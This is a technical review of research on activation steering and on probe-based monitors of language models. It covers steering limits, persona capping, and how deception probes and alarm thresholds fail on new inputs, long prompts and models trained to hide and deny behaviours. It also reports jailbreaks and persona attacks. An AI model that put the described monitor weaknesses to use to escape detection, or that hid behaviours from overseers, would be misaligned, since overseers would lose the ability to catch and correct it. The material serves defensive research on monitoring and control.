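Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B's feed-forward blocks. They used transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and describe a block's computation in terms of features. In later layers, they found "gate" features that push the model towards answering "no". Gates are most active when there is no injection and weaken as the injection gets stronger, whether positive or negative. Hundreds of thousands of other features, which they call evidence carriers, respond to different injected directions and suppress the gates.

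Resetting the top gates to the values they take without injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activation of the most important gate. Resetting the features that most strongly promote "yes" made no meaningful difference, which is further evidence against a simple bias towards "yes".

Zou and colleagues found a similar split among attention heads. A group of 32 heads influences whether the model reports a change, and one or two heads in a later layer help select the position. Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found no single attention head that mattered much. The two tasks differ, since reporting a position requires the model to move information from one place in the prompt to another, which is what attention does.

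Models learn to answer "no" by default after the initial training on text. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported a thought about 40% of the time with or without an injection. In OLMo 3.1 32B, false alarms first fell close to zero when the developers trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones. Training models to refuse also affects detection and false alarm rates. When Macar and colleagues removed Gemma's refusal direction at injection strength 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A low detection rate can therefore mean that the model tends to deny having thoughts, even if the disturbance has registered internally.

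Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, observed such a hidden signal in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They added a steering vector only while the model processed the first turn of a conversation, then removed it and asked the model about the injection. To answer, the model could use only what its attention layers had stored from that turn. The injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

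They then applied the model's final readout to its intermediate layers. A signal appeared around layer 48 and peaked at layers 58 to 62 of 64, where the probability of "yes" approached 100%. It dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the final probability rose to 39.9%, with 0.8% false alarms. But the same kind of document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%.

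Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and answers to plain factual questions shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points. But "yes" answers rose by up to 26 points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several conditions this rise was larger than the one on the injection question, so some of the effect may come from greater uncertainty.

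### Recovering in the middle of an answer

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond to steering when nobody asks them about it. They asked five models to explain various things, and steered every token of the answer towards an unrelated feature from a sparse autoencoder. When asked how to calculate probability, Llama 3.3 70B began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again with a mostly relevant explanation. A judge gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

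Llama 3.3 70B restarted in this way in 7.4% of 4,877 answers, and in 3.8% of the answers its last attempt was better than its first. The four smaller models recovered successfully less than 1% of the time. None of 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. Recovery was most common at intermediate steering strengths. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering led to repetition.

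The researchers then identified 26 features that respond differently depending on whether an answer fits its question. Setting them to zero lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8% (from about 185 answers to about 137). Removing random features with similar activity did not lower it, so these 26 features contribute to recovery, although most recoveries happened without them.

A model can restart after reading its own off-topic text, without detecting anything unusual in its activations. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy the beginnings of steered answers, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases and nearly always improved when it did. In the matching steered runs, the model restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases and improved in about half of those. Steering therefore made restarts rarer and less successful when off-topic text was already present.

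The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. Under continued steering, the text after a natural restart scored 54.5 for relevance. Text that followed an equally long on-topic passage from an unsteered model scored 30.4, and text with no such passage scored 8.7. Recent on-topic words therefore seem to account for about half of the improvement. Some of the rest may be a selection effect, because an episode counts as resistance only if the answer improved, while the comparison texts were included whether or not they improved.

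The study counted only explicit restarts, so it could not detect silent correction between layers. Hahami and colleagues found signs of such correction in Llama 3.1 8B, where the disturbance's projection onto the injected direction shrank from layer to layer. Later layers must therefore have been writing in the opposite direction, but their outputs are bounded, so they can't cancel an arbitrarily large disturbance.

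### Training models to recognise steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report injected concepts. Before fine-tuning, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 7.9% of concepts. Afterward, it detected 95.5% of concepts absent from its training, with no false alarms, and named 71.2% correctly. In Gemma 2 9B, detection was near zero below an injection strength of 1 and above 90% at a strength of 2.

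The trained Gemma model responded to direction more than to size. Rivera and Africa used other methods to build vectors for the same concepts, and scaled them all to the same average length. The model detected 64% to 96% of the vectors whose cosine similarity to the kind used in training was about 0.7 or more, and at most 9% of those below 0.3. It ignored 94% of random vectors, but it had seen random vectors in training, so this is weak evidence of how untrained models would respond.

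Better detection did not make the models more resistant. When Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. One reason is that the originals broke down sooner. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, while the trained models stayed fluent and were often wrong. The training also lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on the MMLU knowledge test from 74% to 51%, and made Qwen 2.5 32B comply with 23% of harmful requests without any steering, up from 1%.

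### Separating a feature's effect from the reaction to it

When a feature is set to an extreme value, the change in behaviour may come partly from the feature itself and partly from the model's reaction to the disturbance. For example, if steering towards fear makes a model write about something feeling wrong, the feature may have produced fearful text, or the model may be responding to the injection. Plotting behaviour against steering strength can't separate these two effects.

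Steering in both directions would help, because Gemma's gates weaken whichever way the vector points. Let E(α) be the change in behaviour at strength α. It has two parts:

- ½[E(α) − E(−α)], which reverses when the vector does
- ½[E(α) + E(−α)], which stays the same

Suppose expressions of unease rise by 30 percentage points at +α and by 10 at −α. The average increase, 20 points, doesn't depend on the vector's sign, while the remaining 10 points are added at +α and subtracted at −α. Only the 20 points can include a reaction that is the same for both signs, but they also include the effects of breakdown and any asymmetry in the feature's own effect. As an additional control, vectors for unrelated concepts that the model detects as often as the original vector would be better than random vectors, which models rarely detect.

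Models rarely seem to react explicitly to an injection when the prompt doesn't mention it. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, "yes" answers rose from 20% without injection to 42% with it. Just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept.

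## What does this mean for controlling a model by steering?

Steering works only over a limited range of strengths, so increasing the coefficient doesn't reliably make a model safer. Past some point, further increases add little safety and greatly reduce the model's ability. That point differs between prompts, and even between tokens in the same answer. Methods that limit the strength, or steer only where it seems necessary, have mostly done better than steering at a constant strength, but they can also do damage that is hard to notice because the text stays fluent.

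### Why more strength doesn't reliably buy more safety

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered OLMo 3 7B towards safer answers. They measured safety on a set of harmful requests and ability on the MMLU-Pro knowledge test. When they steered every token of the answer, raising the strength improved safety to a limited extent and substantially reduced ability. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern. Raising the coefficient above a certain point hardly changed the model's measured cultural values, but perplexity kept getting worse.

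Raj measured how strongly a model can be steered without losing its abilities. For each of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, he picked the coefficient that had the largest effect while keeping the loss of accuracy on three benchmarks within a fixed limit. If no coefficient qualified, he left the model unsteered. He then tested each choice on new questions.

| Allowed loss of accuracy | Combinations steered at all | Effect and limit both held on new questions |
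|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (38%) |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (73%) |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (77%) |

Under the strictest limit, the intended effect held up on the retest in 23 of the 24 cases, but the models' abilities failed it much more often. Some of those failures may be due to the strictness of the test, because Raj required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit. Suppose steering changes whether 6% of 1,500 answers are correct, half of them for the better and half for the worse. Accuracy doesn't change, but the interval reaches down to about −1.2 points, so the setting fails.

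A coefficient α that is right on average can still be wrong for a particular prompt. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the α at which a word's probability peaks depends on the context, and they suggest choosing α separately for each prompt. The right amount of steering also differs between tokens. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) points out that if a method turns every activation to the same angle with the feature, it has to turn the activations of unrelated tokens the furthest, which changes them unnecessarily.

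### Activation capping on the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues used activation capping to keep chat models in their usual role as a helpful assistant. They had three models play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and averaged the activations for each character. The Assistant Axis is a model's average activation in its usual role minus its average when playing a character. A high projection onto this axis means the model is acting in its usual role.

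Projections on this axis fell when users confided emotional problems or pressed the model about its own consciousness. Harmful answers were also more common after a low projection (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). Lu and colleagues therefore stopped the projection from falling below a limit τ:

h ← h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

This is the floor version of capping described earlier, so projections above τ stay as they are.

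The usual range comes from projections of 912,000 samples in which the models answered as themselves or in character. Of the limits tested, which were the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, the 25th gave the best trade-off between safety and ability. It is also close to the average projection of ordinary assistant answers.

Capping had a useful effect only when applied at several layers at once. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 prompts that used a persona to get harmful answers, capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%. The models' scores did not fall on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence.

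This is the best result for a limited form of steering in the literature covered here, but a 60% cut would still leave about a quarter to a third of the persona prompts working, since without capping they worked 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues also chose the settings by their results on these same tests, so the numbers are probably somewhat optimistic. Raj's retests show how often a setting that looked harmless during selection fails on new questions. Every attack in the test gave the model a persona, which is what the axis measures. The cap would not stop an attack that works without moving the projection.

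Steering in the other direction along the same axis moves the model away from the Assistant. Qwen, told to act as a debugger and steered moderately this way, introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. When steered further, it called itself C-17 and said it prayed to "the god of the code". Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, poetic prose at extreme strengths.

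Extreme steering produced a new character, the mystic, rather than a weaker version of the model's normal self or mere noise. Nobody could have predicted this character by extrapolating from Alex Carter. It probably appeared because the far end of the axis is an average of role-played characters, and those least like the Assistant include bards, ghosts and prophets. Capping avoids this region because it never moves the projection past a value that the model often reaches by itself.

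### Searching for the strongest setting that does no visible harm

The simplest way to choose a coefficient is to raise it until the text clearly degenerates, then search below that point for the coefficient with the largest effect that keeps quality acceptable. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) looks for the point of degeneration from above. For each validation example, it starts at a coefficient of 15 and lowers it in steps of one until the output stops repeating itself, then averages the resulting coefficients over all examples. This method checks only for repetition, and the average can be too high for some prompts. For example, if the output stops repeating at 6, 10 and 14 for three examples, the average of 10 is too high for the first.

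*LocUS* (2026) allows a steering setting only if perplexity is at most twice that of the unsteered model and the MMLU score is at least 99% of the unsteered score. It then selects the allowed setting that performs best on the target behaviour. It measures perplexity on Wikipedia articles rather than on the model's own output, so a model can't lower its perplexity by repeating itself.

Raj's study is the best evidence of what such a search achieves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average effect was 0.124 on new questions and 0.125 on the questions used to select the settings. The search therefore finds settings that work, but it is less reliable at finding ones that do no harm.

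### Scaling the push to the input

In *In-Distribution Steering*, Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) compute a separate steering coefficient, α, for every token. They first collect activations from prompts on which the model already behaves as intended, and reduce them to a few main directions of variation. They draw a boundary that contains 95% of these activations, using a distance that accounts for how much the activations vary in each direction. Each token gets the largest α that keeps its activation inside the boundary. If no α does, the token gets the one that brings its activation closest.

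Suppose the wanted activations lie in one dimension, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. The boundary is then at about 15.9, so the rule pushes a token at 4 by 11.9 and a token at 14 by only 1.9. Across seven datasets and six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, this rule had a higher average steering score than fixed coefficients of 1 and 1.5 in every model. It also gave the best overall balance between that score and perplexity.

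However, the rule pushes every token it can to the edge of the normal region. It also checks only the main directions, so it would miss an unnatural combination elsewhere in the activation. The diffusion-based correction described earlier works on the whole activation.

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* scales the steering target by how closely each activation already aligns with the feature, whether it points along the feature or against it. Unrelated tokens are barely steered, and tokens that already express the feature are steered the most. This makes sense for strengthening a trait that is already present, but it is poorly suited to restoring one that has been lost.

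### Steering only when needed

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a classifier at each layer to tell activations on unwanted text, such as toxic sentences, from activations on neutral text. Its output g, between 0 and 1, decides how much of the steering each token receives:

h ← (1 − g)·h + g·T(h)

Here T is any steering method. For plain addition, this means adding gαv instead of αv. The gate improved the trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving ability for the steering methods tested, and it did better than three earlier conditional methods. But the gate depends on the classifier. Where a layer carries little information about toxicity, g stays near 0.5 and every token gets about half the usual steering. The researchers suggest that users can skip such layers.

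Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, use a hard threshold instead. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts that told them to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered them back towards honesty or compassion. One of their methods moves every token below the threshold to a fixed target. The other reflects it to the opposite side, like a mirror. The table compares them with adding and capping, for a threshold of 10 and a target of 14:

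| Projection before | Add 6 | Cap, as in Lu and colleagues | Move to target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 18 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 9.5 | 15.5 | 10 | 14 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 16 |
| −20 | −14 | 10 | 14 | 40 |

The mirror barely moves a borderline token, but it sends an extreme token equally far to the other side. This could put the feature far outside its natural range, as the last row shows. Even so, the mirror preserved the models' abilities best of the three methods Herbster and colleagues tested. All three, including plain addition, restored much of the honesty and compassion.

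Moving tokens to a target worked nearly as well, except that Llama did worse on standard benchmarks when steered towards honesty. Its activations on ordinary questions lay near or below the honesty threshold, so the method kept correcting tokens that had nothing to do with lying. Anyone using a gate should therefore first check where ordinary text falls relative to the threshold.

### Steering only the first tokens

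Zhu and Zhu apply the steering vector only to the last token of the prompt, or to that token and the next few. They tested this on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and five tasks, including safety, politeness and the format of a final answer. Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering and preserved more of the model's ability, though full steering gave stronger control in some cases. On OLMo 3 7B, short steering was competitive with schedules that gradually reduce the strength.

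A short push might be enough for refusals because once the model has written "Sorry", a refusal is the natural way to continue. The formatting tasks are harder to explain this way, because the model first reasons through a math problem and only later writes the answer in the required format. Zhu and Zhu leave open whether the effect persists in stored activations or in the text the model has already written.

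One token can stand in for many only if its push is larger. They show that, for a single attention head, the matching strength is approximately

β = λ · (attention on all steered tokens) / (attention on the one token)

where λ is the strength used on the many. With 128 tokens at a strength of 0.1 and attention spread evenly, β would be 12.8. In their measurements, the predicted strength gave the closest match to full steering of those they tried. A close match isn't the aim, though, since it could bring back the damage that full steering does.

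Brief steering can still be too strong. Cao and colleagues got mostly incoherent answers at a high coefficient even though they steered only the prompt and the first tokens. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Herbster and colleagues steer throughout a conversation to catch drift that begins late, and Zhu and Zhu have not shown that brief steering can do this.

### Side effects that a fluency check misses

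A steered model can write well, do well on knowledge tests and still have become less safe. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied steering that makes models less likely to refuse harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They checked for three kinds of side effect:

- on general ability, measured by fluency, MMLU and school mathematics
- on a closely related behaviour, here refusing harmful requests
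- on that same related behaviour under attack, when a jailbreak prompt comes before the harmful request

One study tested five ways of building the steering direction on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. All five included a safeguard meant to preserve refusals of harmful requests. The models mostly kept their general ability, with the clear exception of Qwen 7B under one method. Safety on plain harmful requests changed by between −10 and +5 percentage points. With a jailbreak added, safety fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of method and model.

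Llama 8B steered with a simple difference of averages is a typical case. Its fluency hardly changed, but its safety fell from 97% to 93% on plain harmful requests and from 55% to 27% under jailbreaks.

The two falls may come from shifts of similar size, though they look very different as percentages. In log-odds, the first is a drop of about 0.9 and the second about 1.2. A model that refuses nearly every plain request has a wide margin, so a moderate push towards compliance barely changes its refusal rate. A jailbreak has already used up that margin. This is an inference from the averages, and Goyal and Daumé did not test it, but it suggests testing a safety behaviour in cases where the model is already close to abandoning it.

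Herbster and colleagues found damage that their coherence score did not detect. They chose steering settings that maximized the intended trait while keeping coherence at 90% or more of its normal level. At those settings, plain addition still lowered Llama's results on all three ability benchmarks. In five-turn conversations about a failure the model was supposed to hide, coherence stayed close to normal under every method, but with plain addition the model reused the most sentences and phrases from its earlier turns. This repetition was noticeable only when comparing turns, because each answer read well by itself.

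Raj limited how much steering could lower scores on three benchmarks, but found losses outside them. When the limit was 3 points, accuracy on school mathematics fell by an average of 10 points. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically significant in just 14 of 56 cases, so the average is more informative than any single result.

Even the intended effect did not always carry over from multiple-choice questions to free text. Steering for sycophancy worked as intended in both directions, but steering towards refusal slightly lowered refusal scores, from 2.62 to 2.51 out of 4. Steering in either direction on hallucination raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08, so steering meant to reduce invented facts seems to have added some.

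### What an extreme push can prove about the unsteered model

Researchers also use steering to find out how a model works. If raising a feature makes the model flatter the user, they may conclude that the feature normally causes flattery. Grant and colleagues point out that some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. At such values, the effect may come from a hidden pathway like those described earlier.

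They give a small example that can be checked by hand. A network reads four numbers and passes them to three ReLU neurons, which output zero unless their input is positive:

- neuron 1: 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5
- neuron 2: b − 0.5
- neuron 3: a + b − c − d

If the three outputs add up to more than zero, the network's answer is "A"; otherwise it is "B". The natural A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which switch on neuron 1 and neuron 2 respectively. The natural B inputs are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which switch on none of the neurons. Neuron 3 is therefore off for all four inputs.

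Many researchers would build a steering vector by taking the difference between the two averages, which here is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now answers "A", as intended. But only neuron 3 is active, so we learn nothing about how the network normally recognizes an A. Neuron 3 is active because the last number is −0.5, while on natural inputs it is always 0 or 1. If we set it back to 0, all three neurons are inactive and the answer returns to "B".

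A hidden route like this can also matter to someone who only wants to control the model. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a signal from the surrounding context and a third answer, "C". Normally the signal must reach 1 before the network answers "C". After steering, 0.75 is enough, so tests with a weaker signal would not reveal the problem. They therefore recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural distribution and repeating the intervention in varied contexts.

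Comparing a steering vector with random ones doesn't rule out a hidden route. Raj found that random directions of the same length had almost no effect on the behaviours he studied, even when he scaled them to disturb the model's other predictions just as much, so the direction matters. But the vector in the small network would pass the same kind of test, since a random vector would rarely switch on neuron 3 by itself.

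Steering gives stronger evidence about what a feature does when the feature stays within its usual range. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum showed that the feature can make Claude talk about the bridge, but it revealed very little about what the feature does at ordinary strength. The blackmail experiments by Sofroniew and colleagues are more informative because they used vectors only 5% as long as a typical activation, though even a vector that small can move a feature outside its usual range. Capping is better in this respect because it only restores a value that the model often has anyway. The fall in harmful answers is therefore good evidence that low values on the Assistant Axis helped cause them, although the combination of the restored value with other features could still be unusual.

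Steering a feature to an unnatural magnitude can also reveal something true about a model, provided there is a way to check it. Herbster and colleagues used honesty steering on models that other researchers had trained to hide a particular behaviour and deny it when asked. An AI investigator using this steering identified the hidden behaviour in about 80% to 90% of cases, compared with about 40% for an earlier honesty-steering tool. The researchers knew what each model was hiding, so they could tell a true confession from an invented one. Nobody has that knowledge about an ordinary model, and steering can make models invent facts, so a confession obtained this way is a lead to investigate by other means.

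## What does this mean for monitors that raise an alarm when a feature crosses a threshold?

An alarm threshold is reliable only on inputs similar to those its designers used to set it. On other inputs, it can cause far more false alarms than planned or miss almost every real case. When a feature leaves its natural range, a monitor may still register a high value, but that value no longer shows how serious the behaviour is. Extra checks can catch many unusual activations, but they also cause more false alarms.

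### From activations to an alarm

A typical monitor first gives every token a score,

sⱼ = w·xⱼ + b

where xⱼ is the activation for token j, w is the probe's direction and b is a constant. The simplest choice for w is the same difference of averages that many researchers use as a steering vector. A monitor can also use the strength of a sparse autoencoder feature as its score, or train a probe on several such strengths. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) warns that different features are not necessarily on the same scale, so each one needs its own threshold.

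The monitor then combines the token scores into one number for the whole text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares several ways to do this, including taking the average, the highest score, the last token's score or the highest average over any short run of tokens. Many monitors also apply the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1.

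Developers usually set the threshold on ordinary data. For example, *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) includes a threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on clean samples, so about 1% of them would raise an alarm. For a rare feature, a percentile over tokens doesn't show which strengths are unusual. Louapre's Eiffel Tower feature is active on 0.007% of tokens, so its 99th percentile is zero.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When choosing a threshold, they counted the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

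### The threshold has to match the alarm

A threshold can fail even on familiar data if developers calibrate it on one quantity and apply it to another. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported a probe that caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. The probe averaged its scores over each response, but the released code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores. When *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) set the threshold from response averages instead, detection fell to 73.2%.

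The direction of that change is surprising because averages normally vary less than single tokens, so the corrected threshold should have been lower and caught more. A few short responses with high averages could explain it, because they add few tokens to the pool but their averages count as much as those of long responses.

Repeated readings cause a similar mismatch. If each reading has a false-alarm rate p and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n readings is

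1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each reading in a harmless task has a 5% chance of raising an alarm, and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one alarm during the task is 23% for five readings, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. A developer who wants at most 5% of harmless tasks to raise an alarm should therefore calibrate the threshold on the highest score in each task.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* calibrated activation probes in this way for three kinds of prediction. In the table, AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

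| What the probe predicts | AUROC | Intended limit on false alarms | Actual false alarms | Cases detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request is high-stakes | 0.94 | 5% | 1.0% | 50% |
| | | 10% | 2.0% | 65% |
| The model will refuse | 0.93 | 5% | 1.8% | 72% |
| | | 10% | 8.7% | 78% |
| An agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.80 | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| | | 10% | 18.7% | 53% |

In the last row, the threshold does not carry over to new cases. If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, there would be only about a 0.2% chance of seeing this many false alarms.

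A probe with a good AUROC can still make a poor alarm, because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, while an alarm uses a single threshold near the extreme end of the scores. Another version of the agent probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts, but at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction. With so few cases, its true detection rate could be as high as about 8%.

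Alarms based on text have the same problem. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a threshold on text similarity gave no false alarms on 192 calibration replies from each of two models. But it flagged 7.8% of one model's legitimate replies and 35.9% of the other's when the replies had new templates and source formats.

### What a score means beyond the calibrated range

A linear score keeps growing after the behaviour has levelled off. In the earlier example, where the activation has length 50, raising α from 100 to 500 makes the raw reading along the steering vector five times as large but adds only about 0.10 to the vector's share of the normalized activation. The behaviour at a reading of 500 is therefore not necessarily five times as serious as at a reading of 100.

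A sigmoid hides this growth and adds unjustified confidence. It turns a score of 12 into 0.999994, which looks like an error rate of six in a million. If all the calibration scores lay between −4 and 4, no data support that figure. Confirming it with 95% confidence would take about half a million cases with scores around 12 and no errors.

If a probe is built from a difference of averages, its sigmoid output may not be a calibrated probability even within the familiar range, because the sigmoid's steepness depends on the length of w, which nobody fitted to observed frequencies. This doesn't change which texts raise an alarm, since the sigmoid preserves the order of their scores, but rounding can erase that order. In the 16-bit format float16, the sigmoid of any score above about 8.3 rounds to exactly 1, so scores of 9 and 900 look the same in a record of sigmoid outputs.

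Designers also choose whether to divide a monitor's score by the activation's length. Suppose a feature has a value of 4 in an activation of length 50. The raw score is 4, and the normalized score is 4/50 = 0.08. If the model also adds an unrelated component of length 100 at right angles to this activation, the total length becomes √(50² + 100²) ≈ 111.8. The raw score is still 4, but the normalized score falls to 0.036.

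| Change to the activation | Raw reading | Normalized reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.08 |
| Unrelated value of 100 added | 4 | 0.036 |
| Whole activation doubled in length | 8 | 0.08 |
| 20 added along the feature | 24 | 0.43 |
| 500 added along the feature | 504 | 0.995 |

With thresholds of 3 and 0.06, both monitors would raise an alarm before the unrelated value appears, but only the raw monitor would do so afterwards. The normalized monitor better reflects what the next layer receives, because the feature makes up a smaller share of that layer's input. But the feature is still in the residual stream. If a later layer cancels the unrelated value, as some layers cancel massive activations, the feature regains its full share after the normalized monitor has missed it.

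The raw monitor has the opposite problem when the whole activation doubles in length. Its reading doubles too, although the next layer receives the same vector as before. The normalized reading can't exceed 1, so at extreme strengths it barely differs between a push of 500 and one of 5,000. Neither monitor detects an abnormal combination of other features if the value along w and the overall length stay the same.

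Raw and normalized scores usually agree on ordinary text. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) found that the two versions of its score performed equally well and that length alone performed close to chance, much as Aparin and Gaintseva found for probes on other concepts. This agreement is expected, because normalizing divides by a length that is nearly constant on ordinary text. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) measured activations at the last token of prompts in four models and found that the standard deviation of their length was 2.5% to 7.3% of the mean. The agreement therefore doesn't show that the two scores would also agree on activations of unusual length.

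Even in ordinary text, the first token has an unusually large activation. In Llama 2 7B, its length is about 2,970, so a probe direction with a cosine of only 0.05 to it gets a raw reading of almost 150. If the monitor averages its readings over the prompt, this adds 7.4 to the score of a 20-token prompt but only 0.15 to that of a 1,000-token prompt, so the score would depend on the prompt's length unless the monitor ignores the first token.

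### Production probes and very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts that often contained more than 900,000 tokens. The long prompts were mostly code, with an ordinary request or an attack added.

| Monitor | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
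|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| MultiMax probe, sum of 20 highest scores | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Rolling attention probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The first three probes look similar on short prompts but fail in different ways on long ones. Averaging the token scores dilutes an attack in a long prompt. If 500 of 900,000 tokens score 10 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.994, barely different from a harmless prompt's average.

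Taking the highest score has the reverse problem, because a longer text has more chances to contain an extreme value. Suppose 1% of ordinary 1,000-token prompts cross the threshold. A 900,000-token prompt is as long as 900 of these, and if its 1,000-token segments behaved like independent prompts, at least one would cross the threshold 99.99% of the time. The MultiMax probe in the table takes the highest value over all tokens for each of 20 learned directions and adds up the 20 values. In a long prompt, ordinary tokens can push this sum past a threshold that worked on short prompts, even if nothing unusual is happening inside the model.

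The rolling attention probe, which Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments, takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. This prevents dilution and reduces the influence of a single extreme token. Training on long prompts also helped. An attention probe without a rolling window missed 87.9% of long attacks when trained on short prompts and 1.3% when its training included long ones, but that training cost 22 times as much. People may also try to evade a monitor, and no monitor in the study caught every known jailbreak.

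### Deception probes on new kinds of deception

A probe can also fail because its direction reflects the particular examples used to train it. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on other kinds of deception. Its AUROC was 0.87 and 0.71 on two insider-trading tests and 0.61 on deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on the new data scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations did contain the information, but the original probe's direction was partly wrong.

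*One Probe Won't Catch Them All (2026)* compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. Choosing a single probe for all kinds of deception improved only modestly on the baseline. Matching the probe to the type of deception could help more, but someone monitoring a deployed model often won't know the type in advance.

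Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested detectors on 13 models trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They trained a separate probe for each model and set its threshold so that 1% of ordinary replies would raise an alarm. When ordinary models lied because a prompt told them to, a probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85. On the 13 trained models, the median was 0.52, barely above the 0.50 expected from guessing. Some of the lie labels may be wrong, because the researchers judged what a model believed mainly from its written reasoning.

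The probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. It still ranked many lies above honest answers, so part of the failure probably occurred because the threshold was wrong for the new scores. Recalibrating the threshold on examples of the new kind might recover some of the loss, but an AUROC of 0.75 is too low for a dependable alarm.

### Checking whether a reading is in range

**Two-sided limits** are the simplest check. Developers record a low and a high percentile of each feature on ordinary data and treat readings outside that range as unreliable. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a paper on classifiers, uses the 0.1th and 99.9th percentiles to mark the ordinary range of activations. Without a low limit, a score of −40 would count as especially safe, although it may be as unusual as +40.

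If a monitor tracks 1,000 independent features and its limits flag 0.2% of each feature's ordinary values, 86% of ordinary activations would have at least one value outside the limits. Developers can avoid this by calibrating on the most extreme reading across all features, but the monitor would still miss an abnormal combination of ordinary values.

An upper limit would also improve a common way to save money, which is to use a language model only when a probe's score is inconclusive. Kramár and colleagues accepted the probe's result when its score was clearly low or clearly high, and sent the cases in between, about 8% of the total, to a language model. This lowered the error rate, although the error bars were wide. The method relies on the probe most at extreme scores, which is sensible within the calibrated range. Beyond that range, no data support the probe's result, so those cases should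 also go to the language model.

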